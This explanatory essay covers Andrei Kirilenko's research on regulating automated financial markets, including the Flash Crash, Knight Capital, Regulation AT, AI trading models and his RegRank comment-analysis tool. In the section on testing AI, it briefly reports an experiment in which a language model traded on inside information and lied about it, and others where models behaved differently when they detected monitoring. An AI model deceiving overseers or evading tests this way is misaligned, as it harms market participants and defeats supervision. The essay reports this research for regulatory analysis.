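# Andrei Kirilenko on regulating fintech, AI and automated finance

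## Why rules written for human traders fail in automated markets

Andrei Kirilenko is a Ukrainian-born economist who studies how automated financial markets behave and how governments should regulate them. He earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania and spent twelve years at the International Monetary Fund, working on financial crises. From 2010 to 2012 he was chief economist of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets. He then taught at MIT until 2015 and directed a centre for finance and technology at Imperial College Business School until 2019. He is now professor of finance at Cambridge Judge Business School and founding director of its Cambridge Centre for Finance, Technology and Regulation.

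Kirilenko's views on regulation grew out of his years at the CFTC. In a lecture reported by the Isenberg School of Management, he complained that regulators still pictured trading as it was in the 1980s, with people in multi-coloured jackets on an exchange floor, when the market was actually a system of interacting computer algorithms. He makes the argument most fully in an article with Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT. *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (Kirilenko and Lo, 2013) contrasts the steady growth of computing power with the old joke that whatever can go wrong will, and adds that with computers it goes wrong faster and on a larger scale.

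The argument uses three terms. Algorithmic trading is buying and selling financial assets by computer program. A pension fund that uses software to break one large order into hundreds of small ones is trading algorithmically, and so is a hedge fund that uses models to pick shares. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that relies on very fast execution and holds positions only briefly. By a 2012 estimate, it made up 40 to 60 percent of all trading in shares, derivatives and major currencies. Immediacy is the ability to trade at once. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so an intermediary who is always present buys from the seller and sells to the buyer a little later. The intermediary keeps the spread, which is the gap between the buying and selling price, as payment for this service and for the risk that prices move in between.

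### The argument

US law on securities exchanges is based on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress passed before digital computers, electronic trading or the internet existed. Congress has amended it many times, and Kirilenko and Lo call the result a patchwork of old and new rules based on outdated principles. Updating it is slow because a new rule has to get through politics, industry lobbying, court challenges and swings in public opinion. Meanwhile, the firms it would regulate compete on technology and constantly change their methods.

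Automation sharply reduced the cost of supplying immediacy, the ability to trade at once. Kirilenko and his co-author analyze this change with a framework from the economists Sanford Grossman and Merton Miller, who in 1988 treated market structure as a trade-off between what it costs intermediaries to be continuously present and what immediacy is worth to everyone else. The firms with the best technology and the lightest regulatory burden saved the most, and the supply of immediacy rose steeply. Its value did not rise to match for everyone. An extra millisecond is worth a good deal to a firm that competes on speed but nothing to someone saving for retirement. The benefits therefore went disproportionately to those who could afford the technology, and smaller investors began to doubt that regulators could protect them.

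It is hard to say how uneven the gains were. Kirilenko and Lo cite a study of the New York Stock Exchange's move to automated quoting in 2003, which found that spreads narrowed and quoted prices became more informative, which benefits anyone who trades. They also cite Kirilenko's own work with Matthew Baron and Jonathan Brogaard on stock index futures, in which high-frequency traders earned large, persistent profits at very little risk, and the most profitable were those that took up other people's offers instead of supplying their own. Both findings can be true, since investors may pay less than they used to but still more than they need to. But the article contains no estimate of how the savings are divided, so the evidence for the word "disproportionately" is mostly the profits of one group in one market.

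The most important part of this argument is that making each algorithm safe does not make the market safe, because decisions that are optimal for each firm can interact in ways that make the whole system more fragile. In an early example, from August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds held similar portfolios because their models exploited the same anomalies in share prices. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Lo and Amir Khandani later proposed an explanation that involved no software malfunction: one or more large funds had to sell quickly, their sales moved prices against the other funds, and those funds then had to sell as well.

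Speed makes matters worse in two ways. A firm that drops some of its risk checks gets its orders in sooner, so competition rewards weaker safeguards. And the people meant to catch errors still react at human speed.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), quotes the official investigation on how it started. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

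In thirteen minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By then the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. Arbitrage programs, which buy in one market and sell in another when prices diverge, spread the fall from futures to shares. Accenture traded at a penny and Apple at $100,000. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to rise.

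Calls to ban high-frequency trading followed quickly. Kirilenko had the CFTC's confidential records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it. In a 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their responses to the selling made the volatility worse. Kirilenko and Lo describe how these traders bought for about ten minutes, until they reached the limit of what they were willing to hold. They then sold quickly into a market with few buyers and passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This burst of trading among intermediaries inflated volume. Because the fund's program set its pace by volume, its target selling rate rose even though no new investor had arrived to buy.

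The published version is more cautious. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded and labelled the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 on offer. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000, and prices fell further. But their second-by-second trading had the same statistical relation to prices as on the previous three days, while the slower market makers' pattern changed. It is therefore fair to say that the high-frequency traders "worsened" the fall only if this doesn't imply that they behaved unusually.

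This supports the 2013 argument better than a rogue algorithm would have, because the market failed even though the fund's program followed its instructions and the high-frequency traders behaved as usual. Other researchers emphasize different factors. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that the arbitrage link between the futures and the main fund tracking the same index may have broken down, while another team found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. Neither account attributes the crash to a single faulty algorithm.

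Kirilenko also conceded in the Isenberg lecture that flash crashes shake confidence for a while but probably have little effect on markets' ability to allocate resources and risks, which weakens the case for urgency. If so, the case for redesign has to rest on the loss of confidence, or on the chance that a later crash will not reverse within the hour. In a 2017 post on the LSE's business blog, he and his co-authors cited a sudden rally in US Treasury bonds in October 2014 as a sign that the 2010 crash was not an isolated event, and called for mechanisms to prevent such crashes.

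### Knight Capital

Two years after the Flash Crash, a software fault ruined one of the largest US brokers in a morning. Much of Knight Capital's business was filling small investors' orders itself instead of sending them to an exchange. In July 2012 the New York Stock Exchange won approval for a scheme to win those orders back, starting on 1 August. Knight installed new software the night before so that it could take part. According to a later Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm, its system took 212 small customer orders and in 45 minutes produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Kirilenko and Lo put the loss at $457.6 million, which effectively wiped out the firm's capital; the SEC puts it at more than $460 million. Kirilenko and Lo blame both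 the software fault and a technological arms race between exchanges and brokers over who would handle customers' orders.

The case also weakens their diagnosis, because a rule against this danger already existed when Knight's software failed. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to its clients, explains that the SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010 and that it took effect in 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls on the risks of that access. Knight broke it and agreed to pay $12 million. The age of the law is a poor explanation of what went wrong, because the SEC had been able to write this modern requirement under the 1934 Act.

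The rule could not make people react in time. The SEC found that, before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, and that nobody acted on them. Knight lost roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted, and the penalty came fourteen months later. The stronger half of the diagnosis is that a safeguard relying on someone to read an email is too slow, regardless of when the statute behind it was written.

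### Hold Brothers

Deliberate abuse can be even faster. The SEC (2012) charged Hold Brothers, a New York brokerage whose accounts gave overseas traders access to US markets, with ignoring red flags that these traders were "layering". Layering means placing orders without intending to carry them out, to mislead others about supply and demand.

Kirilenko and Lo reproduce one episode from the SEC's order. The highest bid for a stock was $101.27 and the lowest offer to sell was $101.37. A trader offered 1,000 shares at $101.34, then placed eleven buy orders at rising prices up to $101.33, which made demand appear to be growing. After others bought all 1,000 shares at $101.34, the trader cancelled the buy orders and the quotes returned to their original levels. This took 839 milliseconds. The trader earned seven cents a share more than by selling at the original bid, or $70 in total, so the scheme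 could pay only through repetition. It ran from January 2009 to September 2010.

Layering was already illegal, and the authorities caught the firm. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, and four exchanges fined it $3.4 million, and the SEC imposed sanctions of more than $2.5 million. The SEC later went to court to collect an unpaid balance of more than $2 million, according to its *Hold Brothers On-Line Investment Services, LLC, now known as Tafferer Trading, LLC* (2014). The weakness was in detection and enforcement rather than in the law's prohibitions, since sanctions came two years after the trading had ended. Kirilenko and Lo similarly say that regulators must revamp their surveillance to catch this kind of fraud.

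### Five remedies and why the authors reject them

By 2013 regulators and commentators had made many proposals for regulating automated markets. Kirilenko and Lo consider five and find some merit in each. Doing nothing would let intermediaries keep cutting costs and make trading even more efficient, but it would not address the concerns of investors who think the market is unfair. A ban on high-frequency trading might calm markets in the short run, but it would also remove traders on whom the exchanges have come to depend. They also find it hard to call a market fair when the state has expelled a whole class of participants.

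A third proposal would give high-frequency traders the formal duties of market makers, so that they could not withdraw when others need them most. They would face higher capital requirements and higher compliance and legal costs, and some would leave the business, which would reduce immediacy in the short term. The proposal also seems to have a difficulty that the paper does not discuss. In the Flash Crash, the sixteen high-frequency accounts never held more than 4,000 contracts between them, so they could hardly have absorbed 75,000, whatever their obligations.

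A Tobin tax, a small charge on every financial transaction, would end high-frequency trading wherever it applied, and much useful hedging too. A bank that sells protection against falling share prices to a pension fund covers its own risk by repeatedly trading the underlying shares, and even a small tax on each trade would make this impractical. The tax can also drive trading abroad, as Sweden's did in the 1980s.

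The remaining idea is to allow trades only at fixed intervals. According to the paper, nobody knows how much immediacy different investors would want under such a system, what they would pay for it, or how they would share the costs and benefits. The one piece of evidence it offers about preferences is that most markets that once ran periodic batch auctions have switched to continuous trading.

They argue that all five proposals address "only the symptoms". A tax changes the price of trading, a ban changes who may trade, and fixed intervals change when trading happens, but none of these changes the regulatory framework or the tendency of individually sound algorithms to interact badly. They want instead to redesign the whole system and supervise it continuously, following four principles they call Financial Regulation 2.0.

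### The case for batch auctions

Later work makes the dismissal of fixed intervals look too quick. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that continuous trading is itself the design flaw, and that exchanges should collect orders over a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price.

Their argument starts from the fact that an exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose the S&P 500 future jumps in Chicago. For a few milliseconds, the price of the New York fund that tracks the same index is out of date. Every market maker with an old quote on that fund rushes to cancel it, while many fast traders rush to trade against it first, a practice called sniping. Because each market maker is racing many snipers, it usually loses, and it recovers the loss by charging everyone a wider spread. Investing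 in speed does not solve this. Between 2005 and 2011, the duration of a typical opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, yet the profit on each unit traded hardly changed. The total profit available from that single pair of securities was about $75 million a year. In a batch auction, a lead of a millisecond seldom matters, and traders who want the same stale quote have to compete on price.

If this is right, fixed intervals treat a cause that Kirilenko and Lo recognise, since they blame the race for speed for both weak risk controls and Knight's fall. Kirilenko's later evidence also supports this view. In a 2017 study of E-mini data from May 2010, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders normally did 34 percent of the buying that took up sellers' standing offers. Their share rose to 58 percent for the last 100 contracts before a price rise and fell to 15 percent for the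 first 100 after it. Kirilenko and colleagues judged this more consistent with sniping than with traditional market making.

The fact that exchanges chose to abandon batch auctions is limited evidence against the design, because what suits an exchange may not suit its customers. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, which summarises a talk by Budish, notes that modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees, and an exchange that sells speed has little reason to make speed worthless. That may not explain why European exchanges gave up their auctions in the 1990s, when the business was different. But those auctions made people wait, while few investors would notice a batch interval of a tenth of a second.

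Batch auctions would still leave many of the problems diagnosed in 2013 unsolved. The sale in the Flash Crash was many times larger than intermediaries could hold, and batching orders does not by itself give them more capital, although Budish and colleagues expect deeper markets as market makers lose less to snipers. The E-mini's fall ended with a five-second halt and a reopening auction, the same procedure that opens the market each day, which suggests that auctions might help in a crash. The reform would not have helped against Knight's software, because an exchange that matched orders ten times a second would have filled the same mistaken orders for the same 45 minutes.

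## Four principles for regulating markets run by software

Kirilenko and Lo set out Financial Regulation 2.0 on a single page at the end of their 2013 article. They offer design principles rather than draft rules, so regulators would have to work out much of the detail of each one.

*Systems-engineered* regulation rests on the prediction that most financial rules will eventually become code that automated systems execute. Regulators should therefore treat a market as a complex system of software, hardware and people, and promote the methods engineers use to manage complexity in transport, manufacturing and nuclear power. At present, an agency writes a rule in legal prose, and each firm's programmers decide what it means for their systems. Under this principle, the agency would presumably write the rule precisely enough to program, and check how it interacts with other rules and with firms'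 software before it took effect.

Kirilenko and his co-author propose *safeguards-heavy* regulation because they think it is nearly impossible for people to manage risk or exercise nuanced judgment while a market trades at machine speed. Safeguards therefore have to work in the same machine-readable formats as the orders they check, under human oversight, and regulators should encourage them at several levels. For example, the trading firm's software, its broker and the exchange might each apply a size limit to an order mistakenly entered for a million shares instead of a thousand. The automatic halt that ended the Flash Crash was a safeguard of this kind, unlike the warning emails that nobody at Knight Capital acted on.

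*Transparency-rich* regulation is the most demanding of the four. It would open financial products and services to continuous audits by the regulator's own "bots", or automated programs. These bots would check for problems during trading, whereas the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC took almost five months after the Flash Crash, until 30 September 2010, to publish their full report. Ideally, firms would also have to disclose to regulators, and potentially to the public, every version of the source code that implements each rule, along with the data they used to test it.

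*Platform-neutral* regulation does not prescribe how operating systems, databases, hardware or applications should work. A rule that required a particular technology would lock in outdated practice and protect established firms from new ones. A regulator might require an exchange to be able to stop a runaway algorithm, but would let the exchange choose the software.

### The legal entity identifier

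Kirilenko and Lo concede that the principles may seem unrealistic, but they cite one existing project, the legal entity identifier, as grounds for hope. The identifier is a machine-readable code of letters and numbers, unique to each party to financial transactions.

Regulators had good reason to want a shared code. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada note in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) that institutions record the same activity in inconsistent ways, and that in 2008 nobody had an overview of the whole market for structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of that year's crisis. If one bank files a borrower under its full legal name and another uses an abbreviation, software cannot reliably add up what the borrower owes them both unless the two records carry the same code.

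The identifier best meets the principles of transparency and platform neutrality, because it shows who is on each side of a trade and works in any database. It meets the systems engineering principle only in the limited sense that everyone adopts one standard. It is not a safeguard by itself because it does not stop orders, though a bank could use it to build a limit on its total exposure to one company.

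The hard parts of the programme remain untested. Issuing identifiers does not require anyone to translate a legal judgment into code, disclose a trading program or let a regulator's bot into their systems. A company's name is seldom a commercial secret, so firms' willingness to use the identifier is weak evidence that they would accept the rest. The CFTC could already see who was behind each E-mini trade in the Flash Crash, so a lack of identity data was not the problem there.

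### Which rules can become code

Some financial rules are almost code already. For example, checking a cap on order size means comparing two numbers. Other rules, such as the ban on layering, depend on judgment. A program can flag a burst of cancelled orders, but the offence depends on the trader's intention, and honest market makers also cancel orders all day.

In discussing where AI can assist supervisors, Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish microprudential regulation from other financial regulation. Microprudential regulation deals with day-to-day matters such as risk management, consumer protection and fraud, where data are plentiful, mistakes do little damage, and the rules rarely change between one decision and the next. Most financial regulation is of this type, so the prediction that most rules will become code may well be right in terms of the number of rules.

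Macroprudential regulation tries to prevent crises, but nobody can state its objective except in abstract terms, such as avoiding severe dysfunction in key markets. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, each crisis differs in its details from the last, and political leaders decide the goals while it is happening. This is awkward for Financial Regulation 2.0 because the rules that are easiest to program govern a single order or a single firm, while the authors' main complaint about existing regulation is that sound individual parts do not make the whole system sound.

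AI may make the translation easier. Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, presented *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* at the annual gathering of central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2026. In the paper, he expects AI to help draft machine-readable rules and search the accumulated rulebook for contradictions. That would save a great deal of labour, but somebody would still have to decide what a vague term ought to mean.

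### Regulation AT and the dispute over source code

The CFTC came close to putting two of the principles into law three years after Kirilenko left the agency. Its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) gives the history of the proposal, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which was published on 17 December 2015. The proposal would have required risk controls at three levels: trading firms, the brokers that handle futures orders, and exchanges. It would also have required automated trading firms to keep their source code and produce it without a subpoena. Many of the 54 comment letters the agency received opposed the source-code provision, the three levels of controls, or both. After a public discussion in June 2016, it received 19 more letters, all expressing concern.

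The Commission approved a revised version on 4 November 2016, by two votes to one, and published it three weeks later. The revision cut the levels of control from three to two. It also changed how CFTC staff could get source code, as the law firm Cadwalader (2016) explained to clients. The original version let staff get the code by asking for it, but now they would need a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for information that the agency issues as part of its market oversight. The commissioners would have to approve either by vote.

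This did not satisfy the industry. An automated trader's code is usually its most valuable asset, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). Giancarlo, the commissioner who voted no, made the fullest case against the provision in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016). He accepted that the agency could already obtain code by subpoena, but objected that a special call would give the owner no say. Someone who receives a subpoena can contest its scope, timing and manner, or claim a legal privilege, before handing anything over. The special call was also no faster, since both routes needed a vote.

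He also doubted that the agency could keep the code safe. Hackers had breached two other financial regulators in the six months after the first proposal, and an attack had taken down the CFTC's own servers a week before the vote. That type of attack blocks access to servers but does not in itself expose their contents. Firms that used another company's trading software would have been legally responsible for providing code they did not control.

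These objections are strong against the CFTC's procedure but weaker against disclosure itself. Giancarlo himself suggested that the agency could protect the code by inspecting it on the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and returning it afterwards. That would work for an occasional inspection, but a regulator cannot continuously audit code that it has to give back. A bot might instead audit the code inside the firm and send out only its findings. Publishing the code, which Kirilenko and his co-author also contemplate, would destroy the trade secret.

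They ask for the code that implements each rule, which could be read narrowly as only the part of a firm's software that enforces, say, a limit on order size. A firm could then reveal its risk checks without revealing how it decides what to buy, as long as its software keeps the two separate. Regulation AT went further and would have covered the trading algorithms themselves.

A regulator also may not learn much from reading the algorithms. Anyone reading the program behind the big sale in the Flash Crash would have found the instruction to sell regardless of price, and might have questioned it. But the code contained nothing about how few buyers there would be that afternoon. If the danger lies in how programs interact, a regulator can start by reading them one by one but also has to observe or simulate them together.

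### The rule that replaced it

The CFTC voted three to two in June 2020 to withdraw Regulation AT, and ruled out forcing firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, said a floor trader from the 1980s would hardly recognise a modern futures exchange. Kirilenko makes a similar complaint, but Tarbert drew a different lesson. He thought the regulation would have "frozen in time" a list of required controls from 2015 while computing power and trading volumes grew.

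This is an argument for platform neutrality, and it shows how the four principles can conflict. The more precisely a regulator specifies a safeguard for software to apply, the sooner the specification goes out of date.

The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, took effect on 11 January 2021, and exchanges had until 12 July to comply. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to every electronic order before it trades, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its measures are "reasonably designed" for these purposes.

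The agency chose not to define "market disruption" in the rule, so that the meaning could change with markets. An advisory subcommittee had told it that it is hard to tell in advance whether a trading halt will be disruptive. The halt in the Flash Crash, for example, both stopped trading and steadied prices. An exchange can program its own limits under this rule, but people have to judge whether those limits are reasonable.

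The new rule is weaker on safeguards than either version of Regulation AT because it binds only exchanges. The SEC's market access rule, by contrast, applies to brokers, as Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* (2020) points out. But the futures industry already had many layers of protection, including filters for mistyped orders, limits on how far prices may move, and switches that cut off a malfunctioning program. The CFTC believed exchanges were already dealing with most or all of the risks.

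Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the principles were too imprecise to enforce and that an exchange's incentives differ from the public's. The agency replied that in 2019 it had penalised the Options Clearing Corporation for breaching similarly general principles. This is good evidence that a regulator can enforce a loosely worded standard, but it does not address the objection about incentives. An exchange that earns money from fast traders has a reason to be lenient with them.

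### Models that nobody can read

Everyone in the dispute over Regulation AT assumed that a person who read a trading program could work out what it would do. This is much less true of AI models that learn from data. Brunnermeier explains that developers write the software that trains such a model, but the training produces a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what the model does. Engineers can record every input, intermediate step and output and still not know why the model sold an asset. The model can generate an explanation if asked, but that explanation may not describe the computation that led to the sale.

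Brunnermeier gives an example of a trading system trained on data from several decades of falling interest rates. Its developers instructed it to maximise risk-adjusted returns. It may instead have learned to hold long-term bonds, because doing so maximised those returns throughout the training period. When rates rise, it keeps buying bonds and loses money. An auditor who read the source code would see the instruction to maximise risk-adjusted returns and find nothing wrong with it.

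In 2013, Kirilenko and Lo asked for test data as well as code. For trained models, the data may be more useful than the code. A regulator who could see that a model had been trained and tested only on years of falling rates would know to worry about rising rates.

In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson argues that the authorities should stop demanding explainable models, a demand he thinks reflects concerns from before AI. A bank that adopts AI gains an immediate advantage, so its competitors have to follow and supervisors can only go along. Banks cannot explain how their AI reaches decisions. The usual means of discipline also fail, because fines, lost reputation and clawed-back bonuses do not deter an algorithm.

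Danielsson wants supervisors to build their own AI and link it directly to the banks' systems to test how those systems respond. These tests would closely resemble the continuous audits by bots that Kirilenko and his co-author proposed, except that the bots would not read code. Danielsson also wants supervisors to track which models each bank uses, who supplied them and how they were trained. Because a crisis could unfold in minutes, he suggests automatic facilities that release emergency funds while the banks' AI is still calculating whether to run.

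His argument from competition is the weakest part of the case. He is right that requiring explanations would be costly for banks, but capital requirements are costly too, and supervisors still impose them. Fines still matter, because the bank pays them even if they don't deter its software. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that the AI engines the authorities rely on must be able to explain how they reached their conclusions. If a supervisor needs reasons before acting on a model's advice, a bank's directors seem to need them too.

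Testing also has limits. A longer version of Danielsson's column, which he and Uthemann wrote for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), cites an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law, but it traded on inside information and lied about it. Testing caught that model, but Brunnermeier cites other experiments, in deliberately constructed settings, in which models changed their behaviour when they detected signs of monitoring. A bank's system could therefore pass the supervisor's tests and act differently on an ordinary trading day.

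### Simpler rules and a human fallback

Brunnermeier asks what regulators should do if they cannot understand the machines at all. He considers a bad case he calls "asymmetric understanding," where AI can predict how people will respond but people cannot predict the AI. His proposals prepare for this extreme scenario, but he does not say it will happen, and he expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

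One of Brunnermeier's proposals is to make rules strict and blunt. He develops it mainly for central banks and their oversight of lenders, but the same reasoning applies to other regulators. A finely tuned rule has more details for a clever opponent to exploit, and tuning it well requires understanding that the regulator lacks. A blunt rule, such as a flat limit on borrowing, restricts good risks as well as bad ones, and Brunnermeier openly calls this a retreat. A simple limit is easy to program, which suits the idea of rules as code, but it fits less well with an approach that relies on regulators mastering a complex system.

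He is also sceptical about safeguards. Automatic halts have worked in past flash crashes, but an AI trader could learn to trigger one to freeze out its rivals or to position itself for the reopening. Switching off AI trading might cause more chaos than it prevented, because algorithms supply most of the market's immediacy and no human traders could replace them. Requiring a person to approve large trades does not solve the problem either. Rare approvals leave the AI unchecked when it matters most, frequent ones lead people to approve everything without looking, and a person who cannot understand a trade approves it blindly however often they are asked.

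He proposes dividing the market instead. Slow, simple orders would go to one venue and fast, AI-dominated trading to another, so that people could keep trading if the fast venue failed. He compares this to watertight compartments in a ship. The division would make trading less efficient in normal times. The proposal is consistent with the view that people are too slow to step in, because the slower venue is already open and nobody has to intervene at machine speed. Trading there also maintains human skills.

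Dividing the market this way is good systems engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with platform neutrality. A venue that excludes AI needs a definition of AI, and firms will build software that falls just outside it. A venue that slowed every order equally would avoid this problem, as would the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed. Brunnermeier also recommends frequent batch auctions, but to make it harder for AI traders to collude by watching and punishing one another. Another of his proposals would bar any AI-based financial product until the supervisor had a more capable model. That would hold back innovation directly, and few public agencies could afford to keep up.

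Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, gave the response at Jackson Hole. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asks whether people are any easier to explain than machines, and points out that finance already has ways to deal with counterparties whose reasoning is hidden. Lenders demand collateral, exchanges demand margin, and regulators require banks to hold capital. These safeguards don't depend on knowing why a trader bought or sold, and they treat people and programs alike.

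Rajan suspects the greatest danger is many systems doing the same thing at once, as in the crash of 1987, when programs sold automatically as prices fell. As a light-hearted check, he asked three AI models to rewrite a nursery rhyme and got three different verses. That is weak evidence about trading, where firms chase the same profits with similar data. Capital and margin limit what each firm can lose, but they do not stop firms from selling together, and a margin call in a falling market can force them to.

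## Using machine learning to study rules and supervise markets

Financial Regulation 2.0 would require regulators to handle software about as well as the firms they oversee. Kirilenko has worked on two tools that give some idea of what this involves, one for analyzing regulators' published documents and the other for analyzing traders' orders.

People in the field usually sort such tools by who uses them. Regtech helps firms comply with financial rules, such as a bank's program for checking customers against a sanctions list. Suptech helps regulators supervise firms and markets, such as a program that scans a day's orders for signs of manipulation. Kirilenko's method for reading orders is suptech. His tool for reading documents, RegRank, fits neither label well, because it was meant to help the public keep a check on regulators.

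### How RegRank works

US agencies generally make rules by notice and comment, which means they publish a proposed rule, take public comments and then issue the final rule. They must legally consider the comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. As chief economist of the CFTC, Kirilenko helped ensure that staff weighed the letters that lawyers, lobbyists and industry insiders sent in. Lynch (2014) reported in the Reuters article *Academics devise formula to gauge how well U.S. regulators listen* that this work gave Kirilenko the idea for RegRank. He noticed that the legal jargon in the letters could be reduced to clusters of basic words, and wondered whether an algorithm could find them.

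*Do U.S. Regulators Listen to the Public?* (Kirilenko, Mankad and Michailidis, 2014), presented at a data science workshop, uses a method called RegRank. RegRank begins with a topic model, a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a collection of texts from the words that occur together. If "margin", "collateral" and "default" often appear in the same documents, the model groups them into one topic without needing their definitions. It then describes each proposed rule, comment and final rule as a mixture of topics.

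The next step is to score tone using a combination of two public dictionaries that label words as positive or negative. According to Lynch, "affordable" and "advantageous" might count as positive, and "exacerbate" and "corrupt" as negative.

RegRank then compares the scores. In a hypothetical example, a proposed rule scores 0.1, the letters about it average −0.3, and the final rule scores 0, so the final rule has moved towards the letters. One such move could be chance, so the authors tested whether the CFTC's rules moved this way consistently. They also tested whose letters the rules moved towards.

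They applied the method to 104 proposed rules, the 67 final rules that came out of them, and about 60,000 comments, all from January 2010 to September 2013. The final rules moved in the direction of the comments, but the movement followed letters from finance professionals, such as bankers, traders and asset managers. They found no discernible effect on content from anyone else's letters, though these seemed to affect whether a proposal became final. In the abstract, reprinted in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Agencies Don't Treat All Comments Equally. Nor Should They*, they add that a proposal was much more likely to become final if commenters agreed with one another and if some comments reflected organised public efforts.

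### Objections to RegRank

Tone is a poor measure of substance. A bank might courteously ask the agency to remove most of a rule, and a campaigner might write a furious letter asking for a stricter one. General word lists also give misleading scores for technical prose. *On the formation of Dodd-Frank Act derivatives regulations* (Mankad, Michailidis and Kirilenko, 2019), a later study that used similar lists, reports the words that contributed most often to the general tone score of the CFTC's rules. Two of them express no opinion in this context: "respect", which presumably comes from "with respect to", and "cleared", which in derivatives markets means that a clearing house guarantees the trade.

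The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness objects that RegRank ignores the quality of comments. An agency ought to give more weight to a letter that identifies a legal defect than to one that only expresses support or opposition. Regulators seem to agree. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency told researchers they valued data and technical recommendations. Finance professionals are well placed to supply both. The CFTC may therefore have followed their letters because the letters were more useful, because the industry had captured the agency, or for both reasons, and word scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

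Some of the movement may also be trivial. Shapiro (2013) studied economically important rules in *When Will They Listen?* and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a policy change.

Another difficulty is that agencies answer comments in the preamble to the final rule. "Argued" and "concerns" are among the most common tone words in the CFTC's final rules but not in its proposals, which suggests that the 2019 study scored these replies along with the rules. If RegRank did the same, a final rule could appear to move towards the comment letters because the agency had summarised them before rejecting them. Such rejections would not be unusual, since *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in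 which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Measuring the Impact of Public Comments* (2014) describes a problem for all research of this kind. It is hard to attribute changes in a rule to comment letters, because the agency also does its own analysis and talks to many people between the proposal and the final rule. Later evidence from the SEC suggests that some influence comes before the proposal. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, firms that met SEC officials were about 7 percentage points more likely to find their views reflected in the *proposed* rule. Meetings accompanied 15 percent of firms' responses and about 1 percent of those from retail investors. RegRank takes the proposal as its starting point, so it would miss this earlier influence. A more recent project,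 *SEC Rulemaking*, partly fills this gap by applying large language models to 84,826 comments and 5,700 memoranda, including records of such meetings.

Dennis Kelleher, chief executive of Better Markets, objected to the word "public". He said an overwhelming majority of comments come from the industry, its trade groups and its "purchased mouthpieces", so an algorithm that seems to show regulators listening to the public really shows them listening to the industry. RegRank largely concedes this, since its results separate insiders from everyone else.

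His claim about numbers is harder to support. Mankad and colleagues sorted about 31,000 comments by author, and only about 12 percent came from banks, asset managers, exchanges, brokers and their representatives. Another 71 percent fell into a residual category, which could include some of Kelleher's mouthpieces. But exchanges, brokers and other market operators commented on 143 of 157 proposals, while individuals commented on 78. On many technical rules, the agency heard from few commenters outside the industry.

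### The order of the Dodd-Frank rules

The 2019 study examines the order in which the CFTC issued rules, how quickly it finished them and how much they changed. Unlike RegRank, it does not test whether the rules moved towards the comments, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding.

In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2007–2009 crisis. The Act made the CFTC the main US regulator of swaps, private contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. By August 2013 the agency had issued 157 proposals and received about 30,000 comments. By April 2016 it had turned 125 of the proposals into 73 final rules, often by combining several into one.

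Mankad and colleagues found that procedural rules on what firms had to do, such as how to report trades, came before the definitions that settled which firms and contracts those rules covered. Trade publications were discussing final reporting requirements for swaps before anyone knew what would legally count as a swap. The eventual definition ran to several hundred pages.

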